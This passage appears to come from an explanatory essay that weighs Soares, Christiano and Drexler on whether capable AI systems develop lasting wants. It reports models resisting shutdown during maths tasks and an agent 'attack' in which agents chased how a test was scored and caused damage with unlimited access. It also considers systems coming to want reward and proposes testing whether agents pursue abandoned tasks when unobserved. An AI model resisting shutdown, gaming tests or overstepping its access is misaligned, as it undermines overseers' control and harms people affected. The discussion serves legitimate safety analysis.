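 He can still say that the wants of current systems are mostly under their users' control.

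He also agreed with Soares that more capable systems are more likely to want things in a lasting way, but for a different reason. Training rewards a system in many situations, so he thought a capable one might come to want reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with it. He did not think this had much to do with task length, and he said every new language model gives us some evidence about it.

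### Long tasks in 2026

Language-model agents now work for hours and get round obstacles that nobody warned them about, so they clearly want things in Soares's behaviourist sense. He was right that such wanting would arrive together with success at longer tasks, although this was nearly true by definition.

Christiano's account of where the wants come from has held up better so far. A scheduled assistant works through whatever its user puts on the checklist, and most of the models that resisted shutdown while solving maths problems largely stopped when their instructions were clearer. Soares can fairly reply that he meant much more capable systems. As the table shows, a system that would probably fail to prevent a shutdown may have good reason to cooperate.

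The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain by the prompt alone, because the agents apparently focused mainly on how the test was scored. This fits Soares's warning that a system may pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, but it fits Christiano's prediction about reward at least as well.

The attack is also a reason not to take too much comfort from Drexler. The agents were responsive in his sense, because they were working on a test that people had given them, and there is little sign that they were trying to preserve themselves, but they still did the damage. A system with no drive to survive can still do harm in the course of a task, particularly if nobody has limited what it can access.

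Drexler may well be right that intelligence alone doesn't produce lasting goals. But developers are training systems to finish long tasks, and giving them memory, tools and timers, because customers find such systems useful. To learn whether this produces goals that outlast a prompt, researchers would have to tell an agent plainly to drop one task and start another, then see whether it kept working on the first when it had no reason to think anyone would notice.
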